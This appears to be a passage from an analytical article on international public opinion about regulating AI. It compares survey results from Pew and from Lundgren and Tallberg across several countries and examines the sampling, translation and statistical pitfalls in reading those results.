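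Counting only the nine middle-income countries from 2025 makes the rounds more comparable. Their medians were 50% for the United States, 42% for the EU and 39% for China. The change in the kind of country surveyed therefore explains most of China's apparent rise from 27% to 43% and part of the EU's fall, but not the lower figure for the United States. Trust in the United States may have dropped, or Bangladesh and Peru may differ from Kenya and India. Only surveying the same countries again could show which explanation is right.

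### Seven countries, three choices

Pew asked who would regulate AI well, but not whether AI needs regulation or who should regulate it. Lundgren and Tallberg asked the last two questions in the seven-country survey of December 2025. The last column adds Pew's 2025 trust figures, which don't cover China because Pew did not survey people there.

| Country | Agree that AI requires regulation (average, 1–7) | Preferred regulator | Preferred level | Trust own country to regulate AI (%) |
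|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | government | national | – |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | government | international | 57 |
| United States | 5.40 | government | no clear preference | 44 |
| Germany | 5.30 | government | international | 70 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | technology firms, slightly | international | 36 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | no clear preference | international | 64 |
| India | 4.77 | no clear preference | international | 89 |

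China's lead over the United Kingdom in support for regulation is well within the margin of error of about 0.14 points. Its lead over the United States is 0.19 points, which exceeds the margin of about 0.08. But when the researchers held age, education, income and attitudes fixed, China fell 0.30 points below the United Kingdom. Income accounts for roughly 0.2 points of that change. The survey put 54% of British respondents and 11% of Chinese respondents in the low-income group, and low-income people were less supportive of regulation. Since each country had its own income brackets, the adjusted ranking partly depends on where the study drew them.

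People chose rules for safety over rules for innovation most consistently in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. The preference was weaker in Brazil and South Africa and modest in India. In China it was not statistically significant with the survey weights (p = 0.072), but it was without them. American respondents' preference for safety and government authority conflicts with their government's approach, which the study describes as market-led and focused on innovation.

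Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that Brazilians and South Africans are more open to self-regulation because people turn to private alternatives where the state is less able to govern a complex technology. This explanation fits Brazil, where people had low trust in their country to regulate AI. It fits South Africa poorly, because 64% of people there trusted their country to do so. It also fits India poorly, because trust was higher still there but people had no clear preference for government regulation. Perhaps Indians trust firms about as much as officials. Brazilians and South Africans also preferred firms only for AI in the workplace, not in policing or warfare, so their preference may reflect a view that employers should run workplaces.

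People in China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, were the least interested in international rules. People who expect their country to lead may see an international agreement as a limit on it. That would explain the Chinese preference for national rules better than the American result, because few Americans think their country is ahead.

### Who the respondents were

The Indian and South African averages are less reliable than would normally be expected from samples of 2,000. Online panels in poorer countries tend to attract educated people in cities. Only 5% of the Indian sample, about 107 people, had a low level of education, while 58% had a high level. Those 107 people probably account for about half of the weighted Indian result, judging by how widely the survey weights vary. That would make the result no more precise than one from a random sample of about 310 people.

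Weighting can't make the less-educated people in an online sample typical of less-educated people in general. A farmer with little schooling who belongs to an online survey panel has internet access and is used to answering questionnaires, and her views of technology may be quite different from her neighbours'. Pew avoided this problem in India by interviewing people face to face. The problem is milder in Britain, where only 3% of the online sample had a low level of education.

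In India, 47% of respondents passed the study's attention check, compared with 57% in the United States and 69% in China. Careless answers pull an average towards the middle of the scale, which could partly explain India's low score. Carelessness is unlikely to explain South Africa's low score, because South Africans passed the check most often.

Professional translators put the English questionnaire into each country's official languages, but even a correct translation can change a question's meaning. A Chinese translator could render "regulation" as *jianguan*, which suggests supervision by an authority, or *guifan*, which suggests bringing something into line with a standard. More people might accept *guifan*. A pollster could measure the effect by giving each wording to a random half of the Chinese sample.

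### Optimism and regulation in China

The Chinese public is hopeful about AI, confident in its government and strongly in favour of regulation. In a 2023 KPMG study, 86% of people in China had confidence in the government on AI, compared with 49% in the United States and 45% in the United Kingdom. Trust in the technology is also high in China. Realtid's Swedish article *AI skulle vinna världen, istället växer misstron* puts it at between 72% and 87%, depending on the survey, and cites Edelman Trust Barometer figures of 32% for the United States and 36% for the United Kingdom.

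These attitudes conflict only if regulation means holding AI back. Chinese respondents in the choice experiment most favoured national rules written by government, whether the purpose was safety or innovation. Someone who expects the state to steer the AI industry can see regulation as part of building it. Confidence that the government can enforce rules may even increase support for them. In the 2023 American survey by Bullock and colleagues, people who believed governments could regulate AI were more supportive of slowing it down, which hints at this effect.

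The way people use rating scales may explain some of the Chinese result. Respondents in China rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg think reflects a style of answering rather than stronger support. If that style raised China's score by 0.2 points on whether AI requires regulation, support there would be level with support in the United States. Questions that ask people to choose between two proposals don't have this problem, because nobody can favour both.

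It is harder to tell how candid respondents in China were. The study classes the country as a closed autocracy, and people there may hesitate to tell a survey company that they distrust the government, which could inflate the 86%. This hesitation should have less effect on responses to the statement that AI requires regulation, which doesn't mention the government. The effect on the choice experiment should be between these two, because people could pick a proposal from technology firms for its other features, without implying that they distrust the government.

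Researchers can get around this reluctance with a list experiment. They show a random half of respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "I trust the government to regulate AI". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.8, about 70% agree with the added statement, although no individual has revealed their opinion of it. Comparing that figure with the answers to a direct question would show how much people were holding back.

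### From countries to individuals

Across the six countries in both surveys, agreement that AI requires regulation tends to be lower where trust in one's own country is higher (a correlation of −0.70). This pattern in national averages is not enough to conclude that people who trust the authorities see less need for rules.

This conclusion is weak because it rests on only six countries, and without India the correlation shrinks to −0.23. It also comes from comparing countries, and when Lundgren and Tallberg compared individuals within the same country, they found no clear link between trust in government and support for regulation. India's high trust and low support may have separate causes, such as confidence in the nation and little familiarity with AI.

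Averages can even point in the opposite direction from the people behind them. Imagine two countries in which people who distrust the government are the keener on regulation. In the first, 80% trust the government, and regulation has the support of 70% of them and 90% of the rest. In the second, 40% trust the government, and the corresponding figures are 50% and 60%. Total support is then

first country: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 90% = 74%

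second country: 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 60% = 56%

Support for regulation is higher in the more trusting of the two countries, even though less trusting people are more likely to support it within each country. Something else about the more trusting country, perhaps a recent scandal involving AI, has raised support among everyone there.

In many of the countries Pew surveyed, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Across the 25 countries, however, the share of people who had heard a lot has almost no correlation with the share who were mainly excited (−0.12), and a weak positive correlation with the share who were mainly concerned (0.36). Richer countries have both more news about AI and more worry about it, which hides the link between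 hearing about AI and being excited about it among individuals.

Americans who distrust AI companies are more in favour of slowing AI down, but this result still needs testing in other countries. The seven-country study asked only whether AI requires regulation, and Pew's 25-country survey asked about neither AI companies nor a slowdown. Neither can show whether the same pattern holds in Germany or Brazil, for example, because that requires asking the same people about both trust in AI companies and slowing AI down.
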